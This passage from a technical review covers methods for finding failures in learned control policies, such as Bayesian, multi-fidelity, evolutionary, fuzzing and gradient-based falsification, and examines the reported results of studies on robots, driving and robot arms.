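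The other number is the range for the car's maximum speed, printed as 0.55 to 0.75. Gymnasium's documentation page *Mountain Car Continuous* gives the default limit as 0.07, and *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) used 0.055 to 0.075 for the same task, so this is probably another misplaced decimal point. If the experiment did use the printed range, this one of the five numbers had no effect, because under the environment's equations of motion even the strongest engine in the search can bring the car to a speed of only about 0.1.

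### A hundred sensor errors

Ghosh and colleagues also searched over a disturbance with a separate value at every time step. A car drives at 3 m/s towards an obstacle 5 m away. At each of 100 steps, a sensor reports the obstacle's position with an error of up to half a metre, and the search chooses all 100 readings. The controller is a simple linear formula rather than a learned policy, and it sets the acceleration from the car's speed and its distance to the reported position.

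Each method had 250 calls and was repeated ten times. Bayesian optimization over all 100 readings found the most counterexamples, and random testing found the fewest. The worst overshoot averaged 1.4 cm for that search and 0.7 cm for random testing.

Failures were easy to find in this task because the formula steers the car towards the reported position itself. Even with a perfect sensor, the car would stop at the obstacle with a margin of about zero. The search also stayed far from the worst case. A sensor that read 5.5 m at every step should draw the car up to half a metre past the obstacle, if the car has time to settle. The experiment does show that a Gaussian process with 100 inputs can beat random testing within 250 calls, at least on a task like this one, where the margin is probably close to a weighted average of the readings.

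In the same test, random embedding reduced the search to 15, 20, 25 or 30 numbers, which a fixed random matrix maps to the 100 readings. This method suits problems in which only a few directions matter. The results got worse as the search used fewer numbers, perhaps because the mapping makes it hard to produce readings that all err in the same direction.

*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) credits Deshmukh, Horvat and colleagues with proposing random embedding for falsification in *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems through Bayesian Optimization* (2017). It credits Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues with bringing in two later variants, TuRBO and πBO, in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Bayesian Optimization* (2022).

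TuRBO fits its model only inside a trust region, a box around the best configuration found so far, so the model doesn't have to cover the whole space. The box doubles in size after a run of improvements and halves after a run of attempts without improvement. If it becomes too small, the search restarts with a new box. πBO lets the tester supply a guess about where failures lie and gives the guess less weight as results accumulate.

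More recent work on higher dimensions mostly concerns training controllers rather than finding their failures. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) tests its method by optimizing the performance of a controller with 14 parameters, which makes two simulated robot hands push two objects to target positions. *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) also uses Bayesian optimization to tune controllers, and recommends it for problems with limited dimensions and sample sizes because Gaussian processes require too much computation beyond that. Bayesian falsification of learned robot policies seems to be rare in the 2025 and 2026 literature.

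### Cheap simulators that guide expensive ones

Another way to reduce cost is to run some of the tests in a faster, less accurate simulator. The 2022 study by Shahrooei and colleagues was, to their knowledge, the first to apply this idea, known as multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization, to falsification. Their model links the margins in the two simulators by

$$\rho_{\text{high}}(x) = \eta\,\rho_{\text{low}}(x) + g(x).$$

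The constant $\eta$ describes the overall relation between the simulators, and $g$ is a second Gaussian process that models the remaining difference. Each run of the low-fidelity simulator therefore also changes the prediction for the high-fidelity one.

At every step, the search chooses the pair of configuration and simulator with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty per unit of compute. Suppose one run takes 5 units of compute and would reduce the uncertainty by 0.8, while another takes 1 unit and would reduce it by 0.3. The scores are 0.16 and 0.30, so the search chooses the second run.

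The 2022 study tested policies for the Gym tasks CartPole, MountainCar and LunarLander. The low-fidelity simulator was the normal one with noise added to its state, or with the state rounded to two decimal places. With the noisy version, the search made 20–24% fewer runs in the normal simulator, and with the rounded version it made 10–20% fewer.

Shahrooei and colleagues manually assigned a computing weight of 5 to each high-fidelity run and 1 to each low-fidelity run. With those weights, replacing 24% of the high-fidelity runs with low-fidelity ones reduces the weighted total by about 19%. The replacement probably saved no actual computation, because a simulator with added noise does the same computation as the original. On one task, the lunar lander, the two multi-fidelity versions also found less severe failures than ordinary Bayesian optimization. The lowest margin averaged −0.36 and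 −0.49 with the multi-fidelity versions, −0.55 with ordinary Bayesian optimization, and −0.29 with random search.

The 2024 study by Shahrooei and colleagues measured the costs instead, and added three driving tasks. It defined the cost ratio between two simulators as the ratio of their running times multiplied by the similarity of their trajectories. The simulators also differed more. For example, the lowest-cost version of the cart-pole used half the pushing force and a third of the episode length. The table shows how much lower the cost per confirmed counterexample was than with ordinary Bayesian optimization in the most accurate simulator.

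| Task | Numbers searched | Cost ratio, most to least accurate | Saving with two simulators | Saving with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 6 | 20.8 | 32% | 50% |
| Lunar lander | 4 | 4.5 | 65% | 69% |
| Highway driving | 9 | 14.5 | 26% | 18% |
| Highway merge | 9 | 2.6 | 58% | 2.7% |
| Roundabout | 5 | 27.2 | 70% | 61% |

The paper prints the two savings for the merge task in the opposite order, which does not fit its other results. With three simulators, half of the merge runs used the most compute-intensive one and only 19% used the least intensive. By the measured ratios, an average run then took 83% as much compute as a run on the most intensive simulator, which makes a 58% saving unlikely. With two simulators, an average run took 44% as much.

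Counterexamples found in a low-fidelity simulator may disappear in a high-fidelity one, so Shahrooei and colleagues checked each of them there. In highway driving with two simulators, 89% of runs used the low-fidelity one, and an average run took about 17% as much computation as a high-fidelity run. But the computation per confirmed counterexample fell by only 26% compared with using the high-fidelity simulator alone, so each run was less than a quarter as likely to produce a confirmed counterexample. Shahrooei and colleagues don't say whether their computation figures include the confirmation runs.

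The measured ratios of running times are also hard to explain. The roundabout simulators differ only in how the other drivers behave, such as how hard they are willing to make others brake, which would not obviously make one simulator 27 times faster. The two highway simulators have 23 and 25 cars and update 11 and 15 times a second, so one would expect a ratio nearer 1.5 than 14.5. Episodes in the faster simulators may have ended earlier, but the paper doesn't break down the times. If the true ratios are smaller, the time savings are smaller too.

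For a fixed number of runs, ordinary Bayesian optimization in the accurate simulator found more counterexamples than the multi-fidelity searches on every task except the lunar lander. TuRBO found the most on three tasks. Less accurate simulators are therefore worth using only when they take much less computation. Shahrooei and colleagues also fit their models to the margin of the whole requirement, so the function they model has the kinks that Ghosh and colleagues removed.

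### Counterexamples that retrain the policy

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, used failures to repair the policy. They tested PPO policies on four Gym tasks, with 200 simulator calls per search. After each failure, the search excluded the surrounding region to avoid finding the same failure again. On average, it found 174 failures for the cart-pole, 80 for the pendulum, and 41 each for the two-legged walker and the lunar lander.

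They fitted a separate model to each part of the requirement, as Ghosh and colleagues did, but in some cases they added parts together, which can produce false counterexamples. Their example is a lander that violates the requirement if its height is below 5 and its angle is below −0.5. The score is (height − 5) + (angle + 0.5), and a negative score is supposed to mean a violation. A lander at height 1 with an angle of −0.1 is safe, but its score is −3.6. They normalised the variables before adding them, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Taking the larger of the two terms would give +0.4, which correctly marks the landing as safe.

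To repair the original policy, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta train a second policy, starting just before the first unsafe state in each failed episode, with a reward that includes the safety margin. They then adjust the original policy towards the second one's actions near those states. PPO's usual limit on the size of an update keeps the rest of the behaviour close to the original.

For the walker, training the second policy took 2.8 million steps, and adjusting the original policy took another 20,000. A new search of 200 calls then found no failures. A policy trained from scratch for 8 million steps, with the counterexamples and a penalty for violations, still had 41 failures. The cart-pole and the lunar lander also had no failures after the repair. The text reports the same for the pendulum, but the table of results lists 89 failures. This may be a copying error, because one of the comparison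 policies has the same number.

The 1.5% bound for 200 passes doesn't apply to these results, because a search chose the configurations. The second search also used the same method and ranges as the first, so both could have missed the same failures.

### How hard the tests were

Failures were common in most of these tasks. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's original cart-pole policy failed in 87% of the calls. In the 2022 study by Shahrooei and colleagues, 20 runs of ordinary Bayesian optimization on the cart-pole found 20 counterexamples. When nearly every run fails, random testing finds a first failure within a few calls, so no search can do much better.

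The policy may not have caused some of those cart-pole failures. The cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the pole within 9° of vertical, but the search could shift the cart by up to 2 units and the pole by about 11.5°. If these were changes to the starting state, about 60% of random configurations would have violated the requirement before the policy acted. The reported margins don't seem to fit this interpretation, because a cart that starts 2 units from the centre should score −1, and the worst margins averaged about −0.10.

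None of the studies reports the number of calls to the first failure on these learned policies. They count counterexamples within a fixed budget, or compare the search effort per counterexample. A search that finds 40 failures in 200 calls might have found the first one on call 2 or on call 160. The first failure is the hardest to find for a policy that fails once in 110,000 episodes, like the humanoid of Uesato and colleagues.

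Such a policy would also be a much larger test. The most complex policy in these studies controls the two-legged walker, which has 24 state variables and four actions, and the search set only three numbers. The humanoid in *DreamTest* has 47 state variables. Several of the policies also choose from a few discrete actions instead of producing continuous commands. The cart-pole policies push left or right, and the driving policies choose among five manoeuvres, such as changing lane or braking.

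The comparisons leave out strong alternatives. Ghosh and colleagues compare their method only with a single model and with random testing, and the 2024 study by Shahrooei and colleagues compares variants of Bayesian optimization with one another, not with random testing. Ghosh and colleagues mention simulated annealing and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, but object that such searches make no use of earlier simulations, although CMA-ES uses the results of each batch of runs to decide where to sample next. *BEACON* (2024) combines Bayesian and evolutionary search.

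## Simulation experiments with evolutionary search and fuzzing

In evolutionary search, the tester simulates a group of configurations, called a population, together and then uses it to produce the next group. The search needs only the result of each episode, not a statistical model of the margin. Researchers have applied it to larger systems than the Gym tasks, including simulated walking robots and robot arms that follow written instructions. These experiments use many more simulator calls.

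### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm works in rounds called generations. Suppose a tester searches over the humanoid's initial lean and the force of a forward push, and four random configurations gave these margins.

| Configuration | Lean | Push | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12° | 20 N | +0.15 m |
| B | +3° | 45 N | +0.12 m |
| C | −5° | 10 N | +0.40 m |
| D | +1° | 15 N | +0.55 m |

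The algorithm selects parents, favoring those with low margins, and here it picks A and B. It then recombines them by taking each number from one parent or the other, so a child might get A's lean of +12° and B's push of 45 N. Mutation changes these numbers slightly at random, perhaps to +13° and 43 N. The tester simulates the child, and if the humanoid falls, the child is a counterexample. A full generation produces many children, which typically replace the members with the highest margins.

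Recombination works well here because a forward lean and a forward push tip the body the same way. It works badly when a failure requires an exact combination of values, such as a knee angle and a hip angle that cause a fall only together. A child that inherits just one of them loses the combination, so the search has to rely mostly on mutation.

### How CMA-ES moves its samples

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, draws each generation from a normal distribution and shifts that distribution towards low margins:

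$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(m,\ \sigma^2 C).$$

The mean $m$ is the centre of the search, and the step size $\sigma$ sets how widely it samples. The covariance matrix $C$ describes which numbers tend to rise and fall together.

Take two searched numbers on a common scale, with $m = (0, 0)$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C$ equal to the identity matrix, so that the numbers vary independently. Suppose the two lowest margins in a batch of six come from the samples (1.0, 0.8) and (0.6, 1.2). In a simplified version of the algorithm, the new mean is their average, (0.8, 1.0). The covariance moves part of the way, here 30%, towards the average spread of these two samples around the old mean:

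$$C_{\text{new}} = 0.7\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 0.3\begin{pmatrix}0.68 & 0.76\\ 0.76 & 1.04\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.90 & 0.23\\ 0.23 & 1.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal value of 0.23 means that the two numbers will tend to rise or fall together in the next batch of samples, because the two best samples lay in that direction. The full algorithm gives the best samples more weight. It also increases $\sigma$ when successive moves of the mean point the same way and reduces it when they cancel out.

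### Rugged margins, parallel runs and many calls

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the margins within a batch, so the size of a sudden drop in margin, such as when a foot slips, does not affect its next update. The same drop would distort a Gaussian process. CMA-ES still has no direction to search in if every safe episode scores the same.

The episodes in a generation don't depend on one another, so a tester can run them all at once. Ordinary Bayesian optimization tests one configuration at a time because it uses each result to choose the next.

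Evolutionary search needs many simulator calls. Twenty generations of ten configurations use 200 calls, which is the entire budget of most of the Bayesian experiments. For the humanoid's 47 joint values, CMA-ES has to estimate a covariance matrix with 1,128 separate entries. Each generation also passes on only its survivors or, in CMA-ES, a summary of its best samples, while a Gaussian process keeps every measured margin.

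Ranking candidates without simulating them can reduce the number of simulations. Xu and colleagues run a genetic algorithm on the score of a failure predictor and simulate only the configurations the algorithm selects. *BEACON* instead adds a statistical model to CMA-ES, and the model chooses test points inside search zones that move during the search. It found a higher percentage of counterexamples than Bayesian optimization alone and needed significantly fewer simulations than CMA-ES. These results have different baselines, so they don't establish that *BEACON* needs fewer simulations than Bayesian optimization or finds more counterexamples than CMA-ES.

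### An archive of different failures

A search for the lowest margin tends to end with many copies of one failure, while quality-diversity search keeps an archive of different ones. In MAP-Elites, a well-known quality-diversity method, the tester divides possible outcomes into a grid. For the humanoid, one axis could be the direction of the fall and the other when it happens. After each episode, the algorithm stores the configuration in the cell that matches the outcome if that cell is empty or holds a less severe failure. A mild backward fall can therefore stay in the archive even if the search has found hundreds of worse forward falls.

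*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) searches for terrain that is difficult for two simulated robots, the two-legged Cassie and the four-legged ANYmal. It uses CMA-MAE, which runs several CMA-ES searches in parallel and ranks candidates by how much they improve its archive of terrains. The Cassie policy was trained with reinforcement learning on stairs, slopes, random bumps and separate obstacles. It receives measurements of the ground height around the robot and has 20 seconds to cross a course 16 m long and 8 m wide.

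Each course contains eight bumps or hollows. Eight numbers describe each one: the two coordinates of its centre, its width in two directions, the steepness of its sides in two directions, its rotation, and its height, which lies between −0.25 and +0.25 m. The search therefore sets 64 numbers. Where bumps overlap, their heights add up, so the ground can rise higher than any single bump.

To decide whether two terrains cause different failures, Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues record five penalties during each episode. Three measure how far the robot, Cassie, departs from its commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The other two measure hard foot contacts and stumbles, in which a foot hits a vertical surface. The researchers divide each penalty by the total of all five and assign each share to one of ten intervals. A sixth entry records whether Cassie's pelvis hit the ground.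 A terrain that makes the robot turn off course goes into a different cell from one that makes it stumble.

This grid has 200,000 cells, but the search can't fill most of them because the five shares must add up to one. The calculated number of reachable cells is about 3,500, and the search filled 930 of them (27%) for Cassie.

Small changes in the starting state often led to very different episodes on the same terrain. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues therefore ran every terrain 20 times and gave it the score

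$$f = \sum_j \text{mean}(\text{pen}_j) - \sum_j \text{std}(\text{pen}_j) - 2u,$$

where $\text{pen}_j$ is the total of penalty $j$ in an episode and $u$ is the fraction of the 20 episodes without a pelvis collision. They set $u$ to zero if none of the 20 episodes has a collision. A terrain with one collision in 20 loses 1.9 points, while one with a collision every time loses nothing. The score thus favours terrains that cause the same trouble repeatedly. When the researchers left out the term with the standard deviations, the penalties on the archived terrains varied much more from run to run.

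Each iteration tested 200 terrains in 4,000 episodes, and the search ran for 1,000 iterations. This required 4 million episodes in total, or about 4,300 for each terrain in the final archive. The search took about eight hours on two consumer graphics cards because the simulator runs thousands of episodes in parallel. Running the episodes one after another would take almost 116 days at 2.5 seconds each, the time per episode in the humanoid experiment.

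Some of the failures were unexpected. Cassie consistently veered to one side on a narrow platform of one particular width. The researchers think that tests on hand-made terrain might have missed this failure. On another terrain, Cassie stepped off a high platform and landed on its pelvis. The search for ANYmal produced 1,129 terrains, including one with an obstacle that blocked the robot completely.

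Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues did not compare their search, which tried 200,000 terrains, with the same number of random terrains. They mention that random terrains tend to be too easy, but 200,000 of them might still have filled many cells. The archive also contains terrains that did not make the robot fall. For Cassie, 332 of the 930 terrains caused no pelvis collision in any of their 20 runs.

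### Retraining on the generated terrains

The researchers then continued training each policy in three ways, each for the same number of episodes. One version trained only on hand-made terrain. The others trained half on hand-made terrain and half on either archived terrains or "hard random" ones, which have random shapes but always use the greatest height or depth. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot's body did not hit the ground. The archived terrains in this test were not used in training.

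| Robot and test terrain | Trained on hand-made only | With hard random | With archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, hand-made | 99.7 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Cassie, hard random | 92.8 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| Cassie, archived | 74.3 | 87.6 | 95.7 |
| ANYmal, hand-made | 97.1 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| ANYmal, hard random | 86.5 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
| ANYmal, archived | 59.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 |

Training on archived terrains gave the best result in every row. The rows for hard random terrain are the strongest evidence, because training on archived terrains did slightly better there than training on hard random terrain itself. The results on archived terrain are weaker evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, the test courses may closely resemble the training courses.

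For ANYmal, though, most of the gain did not require a search. Training on hard random terrain reduced failures on the archived courses from 40% to 12%, and training on archived terrain reduced them to 9%. The comparison also leaves out the episodes used to build the archive, which a developer could have used for more training on hard random terrain. The researchers did not report running a new search against the retrained policies, which could have exposed new weaknesses.

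The method does not guarantee that a robot can cross the terrains it generates, and Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues note that some are unrealistic. The retrained Cassie's 95.7% success rate shows that a policy can avoid falling on most of the terrains, but not that they can be crossed, because an episode in which the robot gets stuck without a collision counts as a success.

### MDPFuzz and its replication

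Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that feeds a program large numbers of slightly altered inputs and keeps those that trigger new behaviour. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) adapted it to policies by mutating initial states, without recombining them.

The tester first runs random initial states for two hours to build a pool. For each state, it runs a slightly shifted copy and divides the change in total reward by the size of the shift. States where a small shift changes the reward a lot are more likely to be selected. The tester then mutates a selected state and runs the policy from it. If the policy crashes, the tester records the mutated state as a failure. Otherwise, it adds the mutated state to the pool if its reward is lower than its parent's or if the episode passed through unfamiliar states.

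The reward replaces a safety margin here. It is available for any policy trained with reinforcement learning, but a low reward does not necessarily indicate danger, since a robot may also receive a low reward for walking slowly.

To measure novelty, Pang and colleagues fit two Gaussian mixture models, which approximate a distribution by a sum of several normal distributions. One covers single states and the other covers pairs of consecutive states. Together they give a density for the whole episode:

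$$p(s_0)\prod_t \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

An episode counts as new if its density is below a threshold. Calculating the density took 0.25 seconds on a driving task no matter how many episodes the pool held, while comparing an episode with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds.

Pang and colleagues tested five policies for 12 hours each, with these averages over three runs.

| Policy | Mutated states run | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 |
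|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 47 |
| Driving, imitation of an expert | 3,167 | 88 | 28 |
| Two-legged walker | 6,602 | 124 | 19 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 161,543 | 136 | 0.8 |
| Three agents that must avoid one another | 531,200 | 81 | 0.15 |

They required every initial state to be solvable, meaning that an ideal policy could avoid a crash. In the driving tests, for example, the car starts at rest and the other vehicles do not cause collisions, so it can always stay safe by not moving. A solvable state may still be unlikely to occur in operation.

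The evaluation did not fully compare MDPFuzz with random testing. For the first driving policy, the two hours of random sampling found one crash and 12 hours of fuzzing found 162, but one crash is too few to estimate the difference well. Pang and colleagues did compare MDPFuzz with a version guided only by reward. MDPFuzz found many more crashes, and they concluded that the novelty guidance helped.

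In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. They first examined the original code and found serious errors. In the task with three agents, the pool stored final states instead of initial ones, so mutated tests often started at or near a crash. In the walker task, about 20% of mutations changed nothing. The code included the reward-only version for just one task, where it still computed the novelty scores but didn't use them. Under a 12-hour limit, this left the reward-only version less time to run tests. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison had the same flaw.

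With the corrected code, the reward-only version found more failures in three of the four tasks, all except driving. In those three, it needed less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12.

They then rewrote both versions from the published description and added random testing. Each of the three methods ran 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks, so MDPFuzz's slower speed no longer reduced the number of tests it could run. The reward-only version still found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every task, including 33% more in the driving task and 175% more in the aircraft task. Changing the novelty model's settings did not reverse the result. Computing novelty also more than doubled the total running time on six tasks.

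Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks and tied with it on the lunar lander, which was the hardest task, with a failure rate of about 0.5%. Only the horizontal and vertical parts of the lander's initial force varied, so Mazouni and Gotlieb could map the failures with 4 million evenly spaced tests. The failures were concentrated in certain regions, including one corner of the map, which should have given the fuzzers' guided search an advantage.

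That result matters for policies that rarely fail. Fuzzing did best on tasks where random testing also finds failures easily. For a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes, a pool of 1,000 random starts would have less than a 1% chance of including a fall. Without one, the fuzzer would have to find a failure using only decreases in reward as a guide, which did not work well even for the lander.

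### Object pose, lighting and stickers for robot arms

Vision-language-action models are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used CMA-ES to search for scenes in which these models fail. The models control a simulated arm through seven numbers, which set changes in the gripper's position and orientation and whether it opens or closes.

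The researchers ran a separate search for each of three kinds of change. The first varied the three angles that set an object's orientation. The second varied the four numbers that set a light's position, radius and brightness. The third varied the two numbers that set where an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, lay on the tabletop. Each search tried 500 samples, ten in each of 50 iterations.

Knowing only whether a task succeeds or fails gives the search little guidance, so Liu and colleagues use a score that rises as the model's action at each step diverges from its action in the unchanged scene. They add a large bonus if the task fails. The bonus is necessary because an arm can often complete a task by a different route, so its actions can change a great deal without a failure.

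They tested four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The table gives the failure percentage, averaged over four groups of ten tasks. "Random" means sampling from the initial range without search.

| Model | Unchanged | Rotation: random / search | Light: random / search | Picture: random / search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56 / 83 | 38 / 63 | 33 / 71 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42 / 68 | 26 / 48 | 21 / 56 |
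| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 / 88 | 12.5 / 34.5 | 14.3 / 63.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 4.0 | 35 / 86 | 5 / 12 | 12 / 46 |

Finding a single failure required almost no search, because even $\pi_{0.5}$, with a 35% failure rate, fails after about three random rotations on average. CMA-ES was useful for finding scenes in which the models fail most of the time, though these scenes lie in a narrow region. In one group of tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed in 98% of trials under the rotations the search converged on, but in only 18% under rotations sampled ten times as widely around them.

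The random column gives the average over random scenes, not the worst of 500, so it doesn't show whether CMA-ES beats a random search over the same number of scenes. With so few numbers to vary, a grid search would also be feasible, since eight values for each of three angles make 512 scenes.

The rotation results also depend on the search being allowed to place objects in any orientation. Liu and colleagues give a knocked-over cup as a realistic case, but some orientations could make a task impossible. For example, if the task is to place an object in a bowl, the bowl could be upside down. Failing an impossible task is not evidence of a weakness in the policy. Moving a light or a picture does not change the task, so those failures are easier to interpret.

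Retraining $\pi_{0.5}$ on scenes from the search lowered its failure rate from 45.5% to 24.3% with the picture, from 12.3% to 6.3% with the light, and from 85.8% to 56.8% with rotated objects. Its failure rate in unchanged scenes rose from 4% to 5%. Liu and colleagues also show a physical arm failing under each of the three kinds of change.

### Counting different failures

A count of different failures depends on how the tester separates them. The terrain archive has about 3,500 reachable cells when each penalty is divided into ten intervals. Five intervals would leave about 250 cells, so the search that returned 930 Cassie terrains could have returned at most about 250. The count also depends on which penalties are used. Two terrains that expose the same weakness can fall in different cells if one also makes the robot stumble more, and terrains that expose unrelated weaknesses share a cell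 if they produce the same mix of penalties.

Mazouni and Gotlieb instead compared failures by their initial states, using a method that places similar states close together on a two-dimensional map. On four of the seven tasks, failures from random testing and from the fuzzers covered the map about equally. On the driving task, failures from random testing were spread widely, while those from the fuzzers were concentrated in clusters that random testing covered less. However, the map can misrepresent distances between driving configurations, which each contain 406 numbers. Similar initial states can also lead to different crashes.

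Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison of behavioural groups for every number of groups from 2 to 40. Failures found with their predictor covered the most groups in almost every case, so the ranking hardly depends on the number of groups. The ranking still depends on the episode features used for grouping.

A developer would want to know how many separate faults to repair. If retraining on one failure also removes another, the two probably share a cause. Pang and colleagues retrained the aircraft policy on its crashes, labelled by hand with the correct manoeuvres, and the number of crashes found in 12 hours fell from 139 to 29. Because they used all the crashes together, the drop is consistent with the policy having had either one fault or many.

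## Simulation experiments with gradients through the simulator

Evolutionary searches and Gaussian processes need runs of many configurations to identify which changes lower the margin. A differentiable simulator provides this information after a single episode because it also computes how small changes in its inputs affect its output. However, the tester needs access to the internals of the simulator and usually of the policy. The failure searches described here cover aircraft, drones, cars, robot arms and industrial plants, but no walking robots.

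### From the margin back to the starting pose

Let $s_t$ be the state of the body at step $t$, $\pi$ the policy and $\phi$ the physical parameters. One simulator step computes

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t,\ \pi(s_t),\ \phi).$$

A small change in $s_t$ affects the next state directly, through the physics, and also indirectly, because the policy chooses a different action. The matrix $A_t$ adds up both effects, and $B_t$ describes the effect of the physical parameters:

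$$A_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}, \qquad B_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi}.$$

Suppose the humanoid's head is lowest at step $t^*$. The margin then depends only on the state at that step, and the chain rule carries its gradient backwards one step at a time:

$$\lambda_{t^*} = \nabla h(s_{t^*}), \qquad \lambda_t = A_t^\top \lambda_{t+1}.$$

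Here $h$ is the head height, and $\lambda_t$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the state at step $t$. The sweep ends with $\lambda_0$, the gradient with respect to the initial state. Summing $B_t^\top\lambda_{t+1}$ over all steps before $t^*$ gives the gradient with respect to the physical parameters. The same sweep gives the gradient with respect to a push at each step. For a policy that uses a camera, the chain rule includes an extra factor, the derivative of the image with respect to the state.

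Take a toy humanoid described only by its forward lean $\theta$, which must stay below 20° for three steps. Gravity multiplies the lean by 1.2 at each step. The policy commands a correction of $0.1\,\theta$, which the simulator multiplies by the motor strength $k$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = 1.2\,\theta_t - k\,(0.1\,\theta_t).$$

With $k = 1$, the lean grows by 10% per step, from 10° to 13.31°, which leaves a margin of 6.69°. The backward pass gives $\lambda$ values of −1, −1.1, −1.21 and −1.331, so one more degree of initial lean reduces the margin by 1.33°. The gradient for motor strength is +3.63, so motors 10% weaker reduce the margin by about 0.36°. This model is linear in the lean, so dividing 6.69 by 1.331 gives the exact distance to failure, and the humanoid fails from any initial lean of about 15° or more. In a realistic simulator, the gradient is accurate only near the episode it was computed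 from, so a search takes a small step and simulates again.

### What one gradient costs

A tester can estimate the gradient without differentiating the simulator by running an episode once, then rerunning it with each value changed slightly in turn. This method, called finite differences, takes 48 runs for the 47 joint values of the humanoid in *DreamTest*. Computing the gradient with a backward sweep needs only one forward and one backward pass, however many values the tester varies.

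The sweep needs the states of the forward run in reverse order, and storing them all can take a lot of memory. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable simulation, describes the usual remedy of storing only some states and recomputing the rest. For an episode of 1,000 steps, storing about 32 states adds only a small, fixed number of forward passes.

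In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) timed episodes with and without the gradient. The last two columns of the table give the time for one gradient as a multiple of the time for an episode without it.

| Task | Numbers searched | Seconds per episode | Seconds with gradient | Backward sweep | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, 57 nodes | 80 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 1.3 | 81 |
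| Formation of ten drones | 1,280 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.1 | 1,281 |
| Highway driving with camera | 20 | 0.70 | 1.72 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Intersection with camera | 30 | 2.22 | 6.65 | 3.0 | 31 |
| Drone with camera, moving obstacles | 12 | 0.39 | 1.83 | 4.7 | 13 |

For the drone formation, computing one gradient through the simulator takes 0.7 seconds, compared with about 13 minutes by finite differences. For the drone with a camera, it is less than three times faster. If computing a gradient lengthened a humanoid simulator's episodes by similar factors, a gradient over 47 numbers would be 10 to 44 times faster than finite differences. Counting simulator calls leaves out this added time, because an episode with a gradient counts as one call even when it takes as long as 4.7 ordinary episodes.

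### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

When the minimum in the margin switches to another time step or another part of the requirement, the gradient jumps. A common replacement is the smooth minimum

$$\widetilde{\min}(z_1,\dots,z_n) = -\frac{1}{b}\,\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-b z_i}.$$

The number $b$ sets how closely the smooth minimum follows the true minimum. For the earlier episode with margins of +0.12 m for head height and +0.05 m for drift, $b = 100$ gives 0.050, and 99.9% of the gradient's weight falls on drift. With $b = 10$, the result is only 0.010, but head height gets a third of the weight. A search using the smaller $b$ therefore works on head height and drift at once. The smooth maximum reverses the signs of $b$ and the result.

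The smooth minimum over $n$ steps can be up to $\ln(n)/b$ below the true minimum, but never above it. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) uses $b = 100$ for distances between robots in metres, which allows an error of up to 0.069 m over 1,000 steps. With this setting, a humanoid that kept its head at exactly 0.75 m throughout would have a true margin of +0.05 m but a smoothed margin of −0.019 m, which looks like a failure. Computing the exact minimum from the recorded episode removes such false counterexamples without another simulation.

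Smoothing the formula does nothing about a jump in the motion itself, such as when a foot slips.

### Descent with linear approximations only

*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) requires linear approximations of the whole closed loop at points along an episode. These amount to numerical values for $A_t$ and for the effect of the input signal, and engineering software such as Simulink can compute them. The method doesn't need the equations of the controlled system or the architecture of its neural network, but the network's activation functions must be smooth, which excludes the widely used ReLU units.

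After each episode, their method finds the moment when the system came closest to a violation and the nearest violating point at that moment. It then reduces the system's distance to that point, without using a smooth minimum. The backward sweep starts from this distance and gives a change to the initial state and to the input signal at every moment, so the search can shape the whole signal rather than only a few control points. The step size grows if the next episode has a lower margin; otherwise, it shrinks and the method tries again.

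The main test system is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The steam flow can vary between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five of 35 seconds. Starting from three different constant signals, descent alone reduced the margin from about 0.2 to about 0.0003 but never found a violation.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore combined descent with two global searches. The first draws random signals and switches to descent after 50 draws in a row without improvement. The second is simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to leave a local minimum. It switches to descent after 30 attempts without improvement. They ran each method 50 times, for up to 60 seconds per run.

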